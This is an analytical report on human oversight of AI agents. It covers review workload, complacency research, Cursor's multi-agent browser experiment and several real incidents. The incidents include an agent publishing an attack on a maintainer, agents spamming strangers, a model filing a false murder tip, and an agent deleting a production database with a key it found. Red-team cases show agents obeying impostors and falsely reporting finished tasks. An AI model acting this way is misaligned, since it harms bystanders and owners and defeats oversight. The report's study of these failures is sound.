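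To monitor an agent live, a person needs the same understanding and has to apply it as fast as the agent works. In another of the lab's tasks, the agent had to label each video frame according to whether a fly's leg was on the ground or swinging. Ryo, the lead researcher, had a quick way to check the results. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so their lines on a graph should rise and fall in turn, and if they don't, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. But this check doesn't catch every error. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by a frame, and the code will still run and the lines will still alternate.

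Steering means setting limits and giving guidance before the run. The lab's team debated how much to tell the agent. A minimal prompt gave it the goal, the data and the desired output, and left it to find a method. A maximal prompt added intermediate steps, file conventions and ready-made functions, and the supervisor worried that it might "smuggle a solution" into the task. In a small trial, the agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt, but the maximal one cost more to run. Someone also has to write the guidance, which takes up some of the time the agent was supposed to save, and they can't cover problems they don't foresee.

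These cases come from one laboratory and a few well-defined tasks. They show how errors can get past careful experts, but not how often. A run of several days will usually leave a longer log, and there is often no reference answer to check the result against. Oversight should therefore be harder for such runs, though the lab didn't test this.

### The arithmetic of review

An overseer who has everything on Passi and Singh's list still needs time to review the agent's work. Suppose an agent makes 40 changes a day and each takes 15 minutes to review. A reviewer with four hours a day can review 16 of them, leaving 24 unreviewed. After five days, the backlog is 120 changes. Clearing it would take another seven and a half days of reviewing, during which the agent would make 300 more.

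The numbers are invented, and 15 minutes may be optimistic. Armin Ronacher, a programmer who maintains software projects, complains in *Agent Psychosis* (2026) of pull requests that take a minute to generate and an hour to review. At an hour each, the reviewer would read four a day. The calculation also gives only an upper limit on the review rate, and measured rates can be lower.

| Arrangement | Minutes needed per day | Changes read in 240 minutes | Left unread per day |
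|---|---|---|---|
| 40 changes, 15 minutes each | 600 | 16 | 24 |
| The same work split into 80 changes of 7.5 minutes | 600 | 32 | 48 |
| Automatic tests reject 10 of the 40 | 450 | 16 | 14 |
| Tests reject 10 and shorten each review to 8 minutes | 240 | 30 | 0 |
| As above, but the agent fixes and resubmits the 10 | 320 | 30 | 10 |

Smaller changes help if the reviewer can follow them more easily or if they're easier to undo, but not if they only reduce reading time in proportion to their size. They can also make review harder, because the reviewer has to work out the purpose of each one.

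Automatic tests help more, especially if they replace some of the reviewer's checking. But they only cover what somebody thought to test. A test that checks whether every help page has a working link and a refund period would have passed the page that said 30 days.

Sampling lets the reviewer choose which 16 changes to read, though it doesn't reduce the work. If the reviewer chooses at random, a bad change has a 40% chance of being read. A fault that appears in one change every day is easier to find, because the chance of seeing it at least once in a five-day week is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. Sampling is therefore a good way to learn what kinds of mistakes an agent makes but a poor way to stop a particular one. If some changes are riskier, such as those that affect prices, the reviewer can read all of them and sample the rest.

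Reviewing the changes an agent made can't reveal a change it should have made but didn't. In July the refund page was wrong because the agent hadn't changed it, so it wouldn't have appeared in the writer's Friday sample of changed pages.

### More people watching

A company could add reviewers, but people tend to do less when others could also act, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968) describes the classic experiment. Students in separate rooms discussed their problems over an intercom. The other voices were recordings, and one began to choke and call for help, apparently having a seizure. Each student believed that nobody else, one other person or four other people could hear it, and could not find out what the others were doing.

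| Other listeners, as the student believed | Students | Reported it before the voice was cut off | Average time to report | Chance that at least one listener would report it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| One | 26 | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| Four | 13 | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

The last column uses Darley and Latané's formula for imaginary groups, 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ, where P is the chance that one listener reports the seizure and n is the number of listeners. By the time the voice was cut off, a victim with five listeners would have been no more likely to have been helped than a victim with one. Help would also have come more slowly, since the chance of having been helped after 45 seconds was about 50% with one listener and zero with five.

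The students who did nothing still cared about the victim. Many had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right. Students who thought others were listening said this belief had not affected what they did.

These students couldn't talk to each other and agree who would act, as colleagues usually can. The experiment is therefore most relevant to settings such as a shared mailbox or review queue, where each person can assume that somebody else has dealt with a problem. The emergency in the experiment was also obvious, while a wrong refund period is much easier to overlook.

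### Looking without seeing

People may also check less carefully when a machine has already checked. In *Lean back or lean in?*, Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) asked 42 students to find manufacturing defects in 320 images of circuit boards. Each image was blurred except inside a small window that the student moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of the board the student uncovered and how long it took.

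Some students looked for defects alone, while others received boards on which a robot arm had apparently already marked them. The robot found every defect in the first three-quarters of the images but missed five in the last quarter. Students working alone found 4.23 of these five on average and those working with the robot found 3.30, so the second group missed more than twice as many.

The two groups spent about the same time on each board and uncovered about the same area. They also gave similar answers when asked how hard they had worked and how responsible they felt. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students with the robot kept looking but paid less attention to what they saw. If so, a company that measures its reviewers' time could easily miss the problem.

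The study is small, and the key result rests on five defects. The reported p-value, .029, appears to come from a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give about .07, just short of the usual standard of .05. The robot's inspection was also simulated. Still, the students and the robot together would have found about 94 of the 96 defects (98%), assuming the students left its correct marks in place, while students working alone found about 80%. But a company would be too optimistic if it assumed that a person checking after the robot would catch as many of the defects it missed as someone working alone would.

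The effect may depend on how reliable the first checker is. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, a study of people checking images one after another, notes that earlier research found no such drop in effort when people checked after a moderately reliable partner, and that a poor partner can make people try harder. This fits Passi and Singh's warning that very reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people become complacent.

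### Not wanting to know

The person who gives an agent its goal may prefer not to know how it gets there. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) gave people a chance to cheat. They saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point reported, so they could make 60 cents by reporting a six every time. Some reported the rolls themselves, while others instructed a simple program to report for them.

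When people reported the die rolls themselves, 95% were honest. This fell to about 75% when they had to write a rule for each number, to about 50% when they chose example data to train the program, and to about 15% when they set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". The results were similar in a study of 597 people and in another of 801 people who could choose whether to delegate. Köbis and colleagues attribute the differences to how explicit people had to be, since someone who turns a dial towards profit never has to write "if the die shows a two, report a six".

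The dial exaggerates the effect somewhat because only one of its seven settings counted as honest, but the main findings held when the researchers looked at the reported numbers instead. A more important limitation is that people usually instruct today's agents in ordinary language. When participants did so in a further study, about 25% of their instructions asked for some cheating, much the same as with explicit rules. In the die-roll task, they asked for no more cheating from a machine than from a person, and in a similar task about paying tax, they asked for only slightly more. The 15% figure therefore doesn't describe agents in general, but it is more relevant when a manager gives an agent a target, such as cutting the cost of refunds, and leaves the method open.

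People and machines differed much more when told to cheat as much as possible. Human agents followed about 25% to 40% of these instructions, even though refusing cost them money. Four language models followed about 60% in the tax task and 95% in the die-roll task. An explicit ban at the end of the user's instructions reduced the models' compliance most. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages may not apply to newer ones. But an employee who objects to an instruction alerts the person in charge to a problem, and a company can't count on an agent to do the same.

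### Does oversight wear out the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation, which she called an irony of automation, that the more work a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, so the operator is least prepared to take over when it matters most. Someone overseeing an agent would likewise lose the skill and attention needed to catch its mistakes.

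The evidence doesn't firmly establish that relying on AI erodes people's skills. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study at several medical centres suggesting that doctors became less skilled at colonoscopies after getting used to AI assistance. This is their closest evidence of a lasting loss of skill in professionals, but the study was observational, so something else may have caused the decline. They also cite an experiment that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. It doesn't show that those people had become less able to think without the model, since they may simply have done less of the thinking while using it.

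*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) is a study of software developers who oversee agents. Several developers relied on the agent's plan when reviewing its work, assuming the agent had followed it. But an agent may not do what its user expects, as with the fruit flies. According to Mitchell and colleagues, experienced developers in this study also assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts are risky, but even a competent reviewer might take them when busy.

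None of this evidence comes from following people who oversee agents to see whether they catch fewer errors over time. The claim that they lose their skills is plausible but unproven. The milder claim that they stop paying close attention has better support and also fits the circuit-board experiment. This paper, the study of developers and *The Oversight Fallacy* share an author, Passi, so they are not three independent sources.

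Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine gives people results to judge, they argue, while an agent takes actions that people have to authorise as it works. They also say that agents are improving too fast for people to keep up. The comparison with search engines is a poor one, but that doesn't show that people can't learn to oversee agents. Mitchell and colleagues add that better explanations and logs help but don't eliminate tiredness, and that people seldom study explanations in detail.

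They also describe a possible feedback loop. If builders treat approvals as a sign of good work and train agents on them, tired reviewers could end up teaching agents to write confident plans that are easy to skim and approve.

Many of the proposed remedies are ordinary management: regular breaks, shifts, and practice at doing the work without AI. Others change how the work is reviewed. An agent can finish a logical unit of work and present all the related changes together, so that the reviewer sees how they fit together. Software can check whatever doesn't need human judgement. A company can also plant known errors in an agent's output to see whether reviewers notice, much as airports insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage.

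Mitchell and colleagues also suggest tracking review times, but planted errors seem to be the better test, because students in the circuit-board experiment who missed more defects spent just as long looking. However, planting errors takes up review time, someone has to make sure the errors never reach customers, and, as the paper acknowledges, managers could use such monitoring to rate their staff.

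### Thousands of agents and one browser

Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026) describes how the coding tool company Cursor got hundreds of agents to work on the same project for weeks. Nobody could review work on that scale change by change.

At first, Cursor's agents all had equal rank. Each checked a shared file to see what the others were doing and claimed a task, with a lock to stop two agents from taking the same one. Agents held the locks too long or forgot to release them, and 20 agents got about as much done as two or three. Cursor replaced the locks with a more flexible system, but the agents then avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. Lin writes that "no agent took responsibility for hard problems," so the agents kept working for long periods without progress.

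This looks like the bystander effect, but the cause may be quite different. The students in the intercom experiment were anxious and torn about what to do, and nothing suggests that the agents were. Lin attributes the problem to a lack of hierarchy.

Cursor then divided the agents into planners and workers. Planners studied the code and created tasks, and could start more planners for particular areas. Each worker completed its own task without considering the whole project. At the end of every cycle, a judge agent decided whether to continue. This structure solved most of the coordination problems. Cursor also tried an integrator, an agent that controlled quality and resolved conflicts between changes, but dropped it because it slowed the others down.

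The best-known result was FastRender, a web browser that the agents built in about a week, writing more than a million lines of code. In an interview with Willison (2026), *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, Lin said about 2,000 agents were running at the peak and submitting thousands of changes an hour. If each change took 15 minutes to review, 2,000 changes from a single hour would take 500 hours. Once a run had started, Lin could stop it but not adjust it. The system also tolerated small errors, because requiring every change to work perfectly would have held up the other agents. Lin said the errors didn't accumulate because the agents usually fixed them within a few changes.

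Another run moved Cursor's own program from the Solid framework to React. It took more than three weeks, added 266,000 lines of code and removed 193,000. Assuming a reviewer reads 500 lines an hour for four hours a day, reading the added lines alone would take 532 hours, or 133 days.

### What outsiders found

Two days after Cursor's announcement, embedding-shapes (2026) reported in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* that FastRender's code didn't compile, meaning it couldn't be turned into a working program. There were 34 errors, and none of the latest 100 versions compiled cleanly. Cursor's tolerance for errors may explain this. Even if agents fix each error quickly, new ones keep appearing, and there may never be a moment when everything works.

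Cursor soon added instructions for building the browser. Willison (2026) followed them on 19 January and described the result in a post also called *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*. He was impressed to get a working browser, which displayed Google's home page mostly correctly but with a huge plus sign near the search button.

Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor's AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) rated the browser's code 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, among the worst 5% of systems the firm sees, and 2.1 out of 5 for architecture. The firm estimates that changes would take about four times as long as in code that meets its target rating of 4. It sells this kind of analysis, and it didn't test how well the browser displays pages. Ronacher was impressed that agents could build a browser in a week, but called the result "pure slop with little oversight" and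 hoped nobody would ever use it.

Willison (2026) reports in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* that the critic embedding-shapes, one person directing a single agent, then built a basic browser in three days, in 20,000 lines of code. It probably does much less than FastRender, so the comparison doesn't show that closer supervision produces better code. But a person reading 500 lines an hour could read all of it in 40 hours.

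### Who owned the browser?

Cursor's roles determined which agent did each task and when a cycle ended, but not what kind of browser a person would have wanted. One agent turned off JavaScript, which many websites need, while other agents were still working on it. Agents also used existing software for parts of the browser that Lin thought they should perhaps have written themselves. When Willison asked, Lin said the instructions had never specified how much the agents should build from scratch.

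Unlike the help pages, FastRender had someone who could explain its faults and trace one of them to his own instructions. But Lin had an easier job than most owners. He writes in *Towards self-driving codebases* that Cursor never intended the browser for outside use and expected imperfections. Nobody had to keep it secure or repair it for customers. Even a Cursor engineer told Goldman (2026), in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, that he wouldn't delete Chrome and switch to FastRender.

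According to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*, planners in a later Cursor experiment sometimes built the same thing twice in different ways or blocked each other with competing changes. Cursor had agents record their decisions in shared design documents and used a neutral agent to resolve conflicts, which had been one of the jobs of the integrator it dropped. The documents could also help a person understand why the code is written the way it is.

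The question of which person is responsible for the result is more pressing for the move from Solid to React than for the browser, because the move affects the product that Cursor sells. The new code passed the automatic checks, but someone at the company still has to decide whether to use it and must deal with any faults that turn up later. Lin writes that the code "still needs careful review", but doesn't say who will review it.

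## What has happened when agents ran and nobody answered for them?

Nobody outside Cursor depended on FastRender, so its faults did little harm. Other agents have caused trouble for people who had not set them up, including a volunteer programmer, a police department and the customers of some car rental firms. In each case it matters who gave the agent its goal, whether anyone was watching, who noticed the problem and how soon, who could have stopped the agent, and who put things right.

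### MJ Rathbun and the rejected code

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python charting library. In February 2026 an account called crabby-rathbun sent the project a pull request with a small speed improvement, and Shambaugh closed it. Matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new code contributions, to reduce the burden on its volunteers. Shambaugh had also set this task aside for beginners. He explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that he had spent longer writing up the task than he would have needed to make the change himself.

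The account belonged to an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. It ran on OpenClaw, new software that lets people keep an agent running permanently on their own machines. The agent responded with a blog post of about 1,100 words attacking Shambaugh, and linked to it under the closed pull request. "Judge the code, not the coder," it added. "Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib." It later published an apology but left the attack online and kept submitting code to other projects.

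Shambaugh learned of the article the same day but couldn't find out whose agent had written it. He asked the owner to get in touch, anonymously if necessary, and asked everyone running an OpenClaw agent to check whether this one was theirs, since an owner might well not have known.

Shambaugh then used a method suggested by a reader, Robert Lehmann, to reconstruct the agent's activity from its public record on GitHub, which hosts matplotlib's code. He found that the agent had worked day and night for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and had published the article eight hours in.

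The operator came forward anonymously six days after the article appeared. In the account Shambaugh published, the operator called the project a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent had its own accounts on an isolated virtual machine. The operator switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent did.

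The operator deliberately gave the agent little supervision. The operator told it to set its own reminders to find projects, submit changes and answer comments, and to keep a blog so that the operator could read about its work instead of receiving messages. When the agent did report a comment, the operator usually answered, "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the article or reading it before publication. On hearing that people had reacted badly, the operator told the agent to "act more professional" and left it running. The account does not include a reason for leaving it running those six further days.

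The agent's character came partly from a text file that OpenClaw calls a soul document. The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included the instruction "Don't stand down." The agent could edit the file, and the operator didn't know when some of the lines had appeared.

Shambaugh set out three explanations and gave odds for each.

| Explanation | Odds | Some of Shambaugh's evidence |
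|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the article without instruction or approval | 75% | It researched and wrote faster than a person could, and made obvious factual errors. It apologised and attacked nobody else, which a troll would be unlikely to do. |
| The operator ordered the article, or saw it and approved | 20% | Nobody can verify the anonymous operator's story. The operator could have sent the agent messages throughout the 59 hours, and waited six days to come forward. |
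| A person wrote it while posing as an agent | 5% | No such attack had happened before. One study estimated that people posing as agents produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for agents. |

These estimates come from one man, who was also the target, and the evidence is thin because the operator released no full log. Willison (2026), in a post also called *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, thought an OpenClaw agent might do this by itself, but noted that an operator could easily prompt one to do it while staying in full control.

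Shambaugh says it makes little difference to the rest of us whether the operator ordered the article or the agent acted alone, since such attacks are now easy to carry out and hard to trace either way. But it does affect what the operator is to blame for. An operator who ordered the article used the agent as a tool to attack someone. If the agent acted alone, the operator's fault is closer to negligence, for giving a combative agent a blog and telling it not to ask questions.

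The six days are harder to excuse under any explanation that involves an agent. They don't fit Matthias's responsibility gap, because once the agent had reported the reaction, its operator knew what it had done and could have switched it off. In a comment from its own account, the agent asked what an operator can do to an autonomous agent beyond adding a note to its prompt. An operator can turn it off, which outsiders couldn't do. GitHub could have suspended the account but couldn't have stopped the program on the operator's machine.

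Shambaugh did most of the repair himself. He spent hours that day writing his own version of events, but about a quarter of the comments he saw still sided with the agent, mainly where people had followed a link straight to its blog. He asked the operator to shut the agent down and GitHub to keep the account as a public record. The account then became inactive. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes the operator's conditional apology: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize."

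The technology news site Ars Technica covered the affair in an article that included AI-invented quotations from Shambaugh. The site withdrew the article and published a statement, and the reporter apologised and took responsibility. More than 1,300 people commented on the statement, and Shambaugh points out that they knew who to be unhappy with. In both cases somebody let AI output reach the public without checking it, but readers of the agent's blog had nobody to complain to.

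### AI Village and the unwanted thanks

The nonprofit Sage runs a project called AI Village, in which it gives a group of agents computers, email accounts and a shared chat, and sets them goals. The agents run for hours every day, and Sage publishes what they do. On 22 December 2025, co-creator Adam Binksmith asked ten of them to do as many acts of kindness as they could by the end of the week. An act would count only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it.

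The agents spent most of their effort on thank-you emails. They carefully checked that each message had gone out, looking for Gmail's confirmation and then for the copy in the sent folder. Binksmith had set the condition that recipients confirm they were pleased. Very few did, but the agents kept adding sent emails to their totals.

AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), the project's own account of the week, says the agents sent hundreds of emails before two well-known programmers, Dan Abramov and Guido van Rossum, complained. Van Rossum, who created Python, replied only "Stop." On 26 December Binksmith banned unsolicited emails and, soon afterwards, pull requests and comments on GitHub. A model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote this account, which carries a label warning of possible inaccuracies.

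The warning is justified. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, went through the project's logs with a coding agent and confirmed the basic story, including a trick the agents used to find programmers' hidden email addresses. But he also traced an email missing from the project's account. Claude Opus 4.5 sent it at 18:43 UTC on Christmas Day to thank Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language, for his life's work. Pike responded with a furious public post.

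The order of events is doubtful too. The project's account places the complaints at 18:10 on Christmas Day, but the log shows the agent writing to van Rossum at 18:28, which is later if both use the same clock. The number of emails is also uncertain. The model's reported total of 157 acts by Christmas Day could be for one agent or all ten. The agent that wrote to Pike had 59 messages in its sent folder, some of which may have been older. It is plausible that the agents sent "hundreds" of emails, but neither source proves it.

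The two accounts also suggest different reasons for the ban. According to the model's summary, the two complaints changed the agents' behaviour. Binksmith, replying to Willison, mentioned Pike's strong reaction and the generally poor reception. If Binksmith's explanation is the better one, a famous person's public anger did more to bring about the ban than the complaints in an agent's inbox.

The project's team already had a warning. In November it reported that four agents had sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists within two weeks, most of them containing errors or made-up information. Many never arrived, because the agents had also made up most of the addresses. Binksmith later conceded that the team should probably have changed the agents' instructions then. Willison argues that the real problem was that agents could write to strangers without a human reviewing the messages,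 and he criticizes the team for treating the inaccuracies as the problem instead.

Unlike Shambaugh, these recipients could find out who was in charge, because the emails named AI Village and gave its web address. The signature "Claude Opus 4.5" still led some people to blame Anthropic, which built the model but had no part in the experiment.

Binksmith stopped the emails by giving the agents a new instruction. Willison at first thought disabling the agents' email accounts would have been safer, but then realised that an agent with free use of a browser could register a new one. The fix depended on the agents following the instruction, which they did. Nobody could unsend the emails, though Binksmith thought they had wasted little of anyone's time.

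### A false tip about a murder

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about unsolved murders. It wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area," and asked the police to get in touch if this was relevant. The page contained no description of a suspect, and the model left the name and contact fields empty.

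Anthropic built, deployed and operated the model. In an automated test, it had told the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the false homicide tip among several kinds of unwanted behaviour, without naming the police department. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the model's instructions, which told it never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or "submit anything destructive", but did not forbid it to submit forms.

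That left the model to judge whether a particular form was destructive. Anthropic's staff could not have predicted a murder tip, but they could have foreseen that an agent doing tasks on random pages would send somebody an unwanted form. On Thompson's view of negligence, an organisation should prepare for that kind of mistake.

Anthropic says the model seems to have been producing example content for its task rather than trying to mislead anyone. That is plausible given the task, but the model's intent would have made no difference to a detective who read the tip.

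Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that the false homicide tip entered the police records but the email announcing it went to spam. Anthropic found the tip in its own logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that the police learned of it on 7 October. Anthropic says it informed them on 8 October, as soon as its technical review was complete.

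The department called the two-month delay "unacceptable". Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that it then searched its records and confirmed that nobody had forwarded the tip to investigators. A spam filter had stopped the message. Otherwise, the police might have spent time on a witness who didn't exist.

Anthropic had the log, the authority and the technical skill to deal with the problem from the first night, but apparently nobody looked until September. The people affected couldn't alert Anthropic because they didn't know anything had happened. This is the opposite of Shambaugh's case, in which the victim knew at once and the responsible person was hidden.

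The form took only moments to submit, so stopping the agent would not have helped by the time anyone noticed. Anthropic then cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. It also built software to block such actions, and in testing the software stopped every case in the report.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

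PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to run their businesses. In April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, described on the social network X how a coding agent had deleted the company's production database, the live one its customers relied on. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

The agent had been doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It ran into a credential problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It searched for an access key and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the key to manage web domains, but the key also gave permission to delete data. The agent sent a single command to Railway, which hosted the data, and nobody had to confirm it. The volume held the live database and its backups, and the command deleted both, in nine seconds by Crane's account.

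Afterwards Crane asked the agent why it had done this, and it listed the safety rules it had broken. The list may have been accurate, but giving it had no consequences for the agent and restored no data. Bovens would class this sort of explanation as information rather than accountability.

The company's most recent usable backup was three months old. Crane helped customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data and changed its system so that such deletions no longer took effect immediately.

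The operator in this case was easy to identify and reacted quickly, but he was too late, as anyone would have been. The time to intervene was earlier, when somebody stored the key in that file, gave the agent access to it, or decided where to keep the backups.

Crane placed much of the blame on Cursor and Railway. Cursor could have blocked the command, Railway could have required confirmation, and PocketOS could have kept a recent backup elsewhere. Any one of these precautions could have prevented most of the damage. In Jiang and Naumov's terms, responsibility was diffused among the three companies rather than falling into a gap.

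### Agents of Chaos

The four incidents became public by accident or because somebody chose to disclose them. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), researchers deliberately looked for failures. They used OpenClaw to set up agents with email accounts, file storage, a lasting memory and the ability to run commands. The agents could also talk to people on Discord, a chat service. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents, sometimes as ordinary users and sometimes as attackers. The paper describes eleven cases.

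In the best-known case, a researcher emailed a secret to an agent she did not own and asked it to keep the secret. She then asked it to delete the message. The agent had no tool for deleting a single email, and after looking for other ways, it wiped its own mail set-up. Its owner had not approved this and lost the use of the agent's email. The message was still stored with the email provider, so the deletion did not protect the secret.

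The agent had been trying to keep a promise, but it had made the promise to a stranger and kept it to its owner's detriment, without checking whether the owner minded.

Other agents also obeyed people who didn't own them. They ran commands, listed files and handed over records of emails when the request looked harmless. One refused a researcher's direct request for private information, but then forwarded the whole email that contained it. In another case, a researcher changed their display name on Discord to match the owner's. The agent recognized the impersonation in the channel they had been using, but when the researcher opened a new private channel, it accepted the false identity and followed instructions to delete its own files.

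These results weaken an assumption behind ownership, that an agent will treat its owner's instructions differently from everyone else's. If it doesn't, an owner who sets a sensible goal and checks on the agent regularly may still have to undo something an outsider told it to do. Some agents also reported finishing a task when they hadn't, which makes their reports a poor substitute for checking.

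The researchers were trying to make the agents fail and picked cases worth describing. These cases show what agents of early 2026 could do in such a setting, but not how often they would do it. The laboratory study also had an advantage over the help pages, because somebody was watching and writing down what went wrong.

### Unknown operators and absent ones

| Case | Who set the goal | Who was watching | Who noticed, and when | Who could stop it | Who repaired the harm |
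|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MJ Rathbun | An anonymous operator | The operator, loosely | Shambaugh, the same day | The operator, who let it run six more days | Mostly Shambaugh |
| AI Village | Binksmith | The project published logs, but nobody reviewed the emails first | Recipients, by the fourth day | Binksmith, who acted on the fifth | Nobody; little could be undone |
| False murder tip | Anthropic | Apparently nobody | Anthropic, after 72 days | Anthropic, but only before the model sent the form | A spam filter prevented most of it |
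| PocketOS | The company | Nobody had to approve the deletion | Crane, soon afterwards | In practice nobody, within nine seconds | Crane and his customers, then Railway |
| *Agents of Chaos*, deleted mail | The owner; an outsider asked for the deletion | The researchers | The owner, afterwards | The owner | The owner |

MJ Rathbun is the only case in which the operator was unknown. For six days Shambaugh could argue with the agent but could not reach anyone able to switch it off, and he has never publicly named the operator. An identifier linking the agent to a person would have helped him, but it wouldn't have made the operator, who was barely supervising the agent, read the article before publication.

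At AI Village and Anthropic, outsiders could have named the operator, or at least the organisation, once they knew what had happened. Those operators needed to look at what their agents were doing. AI Village reacted within about a day of the complaints, though it had failed to learn from what happened in November. Anthropic took far longer to react because nobody complained about a false tip that sat in a spam folder. Operators therefore can't rely on complaints to alert them to work that its recipients don't see or can't recognise as an agent's.

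PocketOS fits neither group. It had a known owner, who was paying attention in time to discover the loss but too late to prevent it.

### How common are such cases?

We can't work out how often such incidents happen from a handful of publicised cases, because nobody knows how many agents were running in similar conditions. We also can't conclude that agents without an attentive owner do more harm than others, since there is no comparison group of well-supervised agents.

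These cases are also far from a random sample. Shambaugh had the time and skill to investigate and a blog to publish the results on. Pike is famous. Anthropic chose to publish its report, and Crane chose to post. A customer who loses a refund because of a wrong help page would probably never learn that an agent was involved. On the other hand, reporters have good reason to cover a false murder tip and none to cover the agents that filled in their forms correctly that night. The first bias means that failures go unreported, and the second makes failures look more typical than they are. It isn't clear which bias is larger.

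Even a company with complete logs has trouble producing a meaningful rate of incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts, or records of its models' activity, for cases similar to four in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

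That is one incident per 120 million transcripts, or one per 2.3 million flagged transcripts. An earlier search covered about 141,000 transcripts from security tests in which Anthropic believed Claude might have reached the internet, and found three of the four incidents, or one per 47,000. The highest of these rates is about 2,500 times the lowest, and the right one depends on which runs could have produced such an incident. All four incidents occurred in tests that the same outside partner had built with the same mistaken internet connection, so they are not a good guide to other work.

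Anthropic published that count on 9 September. It found the false murder tip 19 days later, though the tip had been in its logs since July. Either the search hadn't covered that transcript, or Anthropic didn't consider a made-up witness statement serious enough to include.

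## Does anyone review agents' work before it is accepted?

The public records of software projects are a better guide to how often agents' work goes unchecked than a few publicised incidents. In mid-2025, most agent-written pull requests in popular public projects had no recorded human review. Newer data show much more review, and someone may have read the code without leaving a record.

### The AIDev dataset

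Most of the studies use AIDev, a dataset that Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025) introduced in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*. Their later paper *AIDev* (2026) describes a larger version, with 932,791 pull requests made no later than 1 August 2025 in 116,211 projects. It includes comments and reviews for only 33,596 of these pull requests, from 2,807 projects with more than 100 stars, which GitHub users give to projects to bookmark them.

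Li and colleagues find agents' pull requests by searching for traces that each agent usually leaves. One such trace is the name of the branch, the separate copy of the code in which the agent works. The merge rates in this table come from Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*

| Agent | Trace | Pull requests in the subset | Share merged |
|---|---|---|---|
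| OpenAI Codex | Branch name begins with "codex/" | 21,799 | 83% |
| GitHub Copilot | Branch name begins with "copilot/", plus Copilot's account | 4,970 | 43% |
| Devin | Devin's own account | 4,827 | 54% |
| Cursor | Branch name begins with "cursor/" | 1,541 | 65% |
| Claude Code | The text "Co-Authored-By: Claude" | 459 | 59% |

Overall, projects merged 71.5% of these pull requests. Codex wrote 65% of them, so any average across the subset mostly describes Codex.

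The search misses an agent's work if the developer renames the branch or removes the line about Claude. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026), who leads the engineers at the London start-up Bashi AI, attributes 657 of its merged pull requests to agents. Only 229 of them carried an explicit marker, so the search could miss much of agents' work at a company like this. AIDev also leaves out private projects, other agents and code that developers add without a pull request.

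Agents' work is also difficult to compare with human work. In *VeeReview* (2026), Dautovi and Wu tried to match 3,760 agent-written pull requests with human ones of similar size and date in the same projects, but found no suitable match for 2,194 of them.

### Who leaves a trace of review

*On Autopilot?* (Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues, January 2026) adds 174,567 human pull requests from the same projects and period. It divides the agents' pull requests by whether an agent's or a person's account opened them. It also estimates how much of the code each person "owned" by counting the lines that person was the last to edit before the project's first AI-assisted pull request. Ownership here measures authorship, not a duty to look after the code.

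| Who opened the merged pull request | Number | No comment or review from another person | Average comments | Average reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent's account | 4,751 | 2% | 3.25 | 3.21 |
| A person using an agent, among the top half of owners | 4,953 | 61% | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| A person using an agent, owning no code | 13,618 | 87% | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| A person without an agent, among the top half of owners | 54,261 | 15% | 2.58 | 4.98 |
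| A person without an agent, owning no code | 80,396 | 23% | 2.99 | 5.52 |
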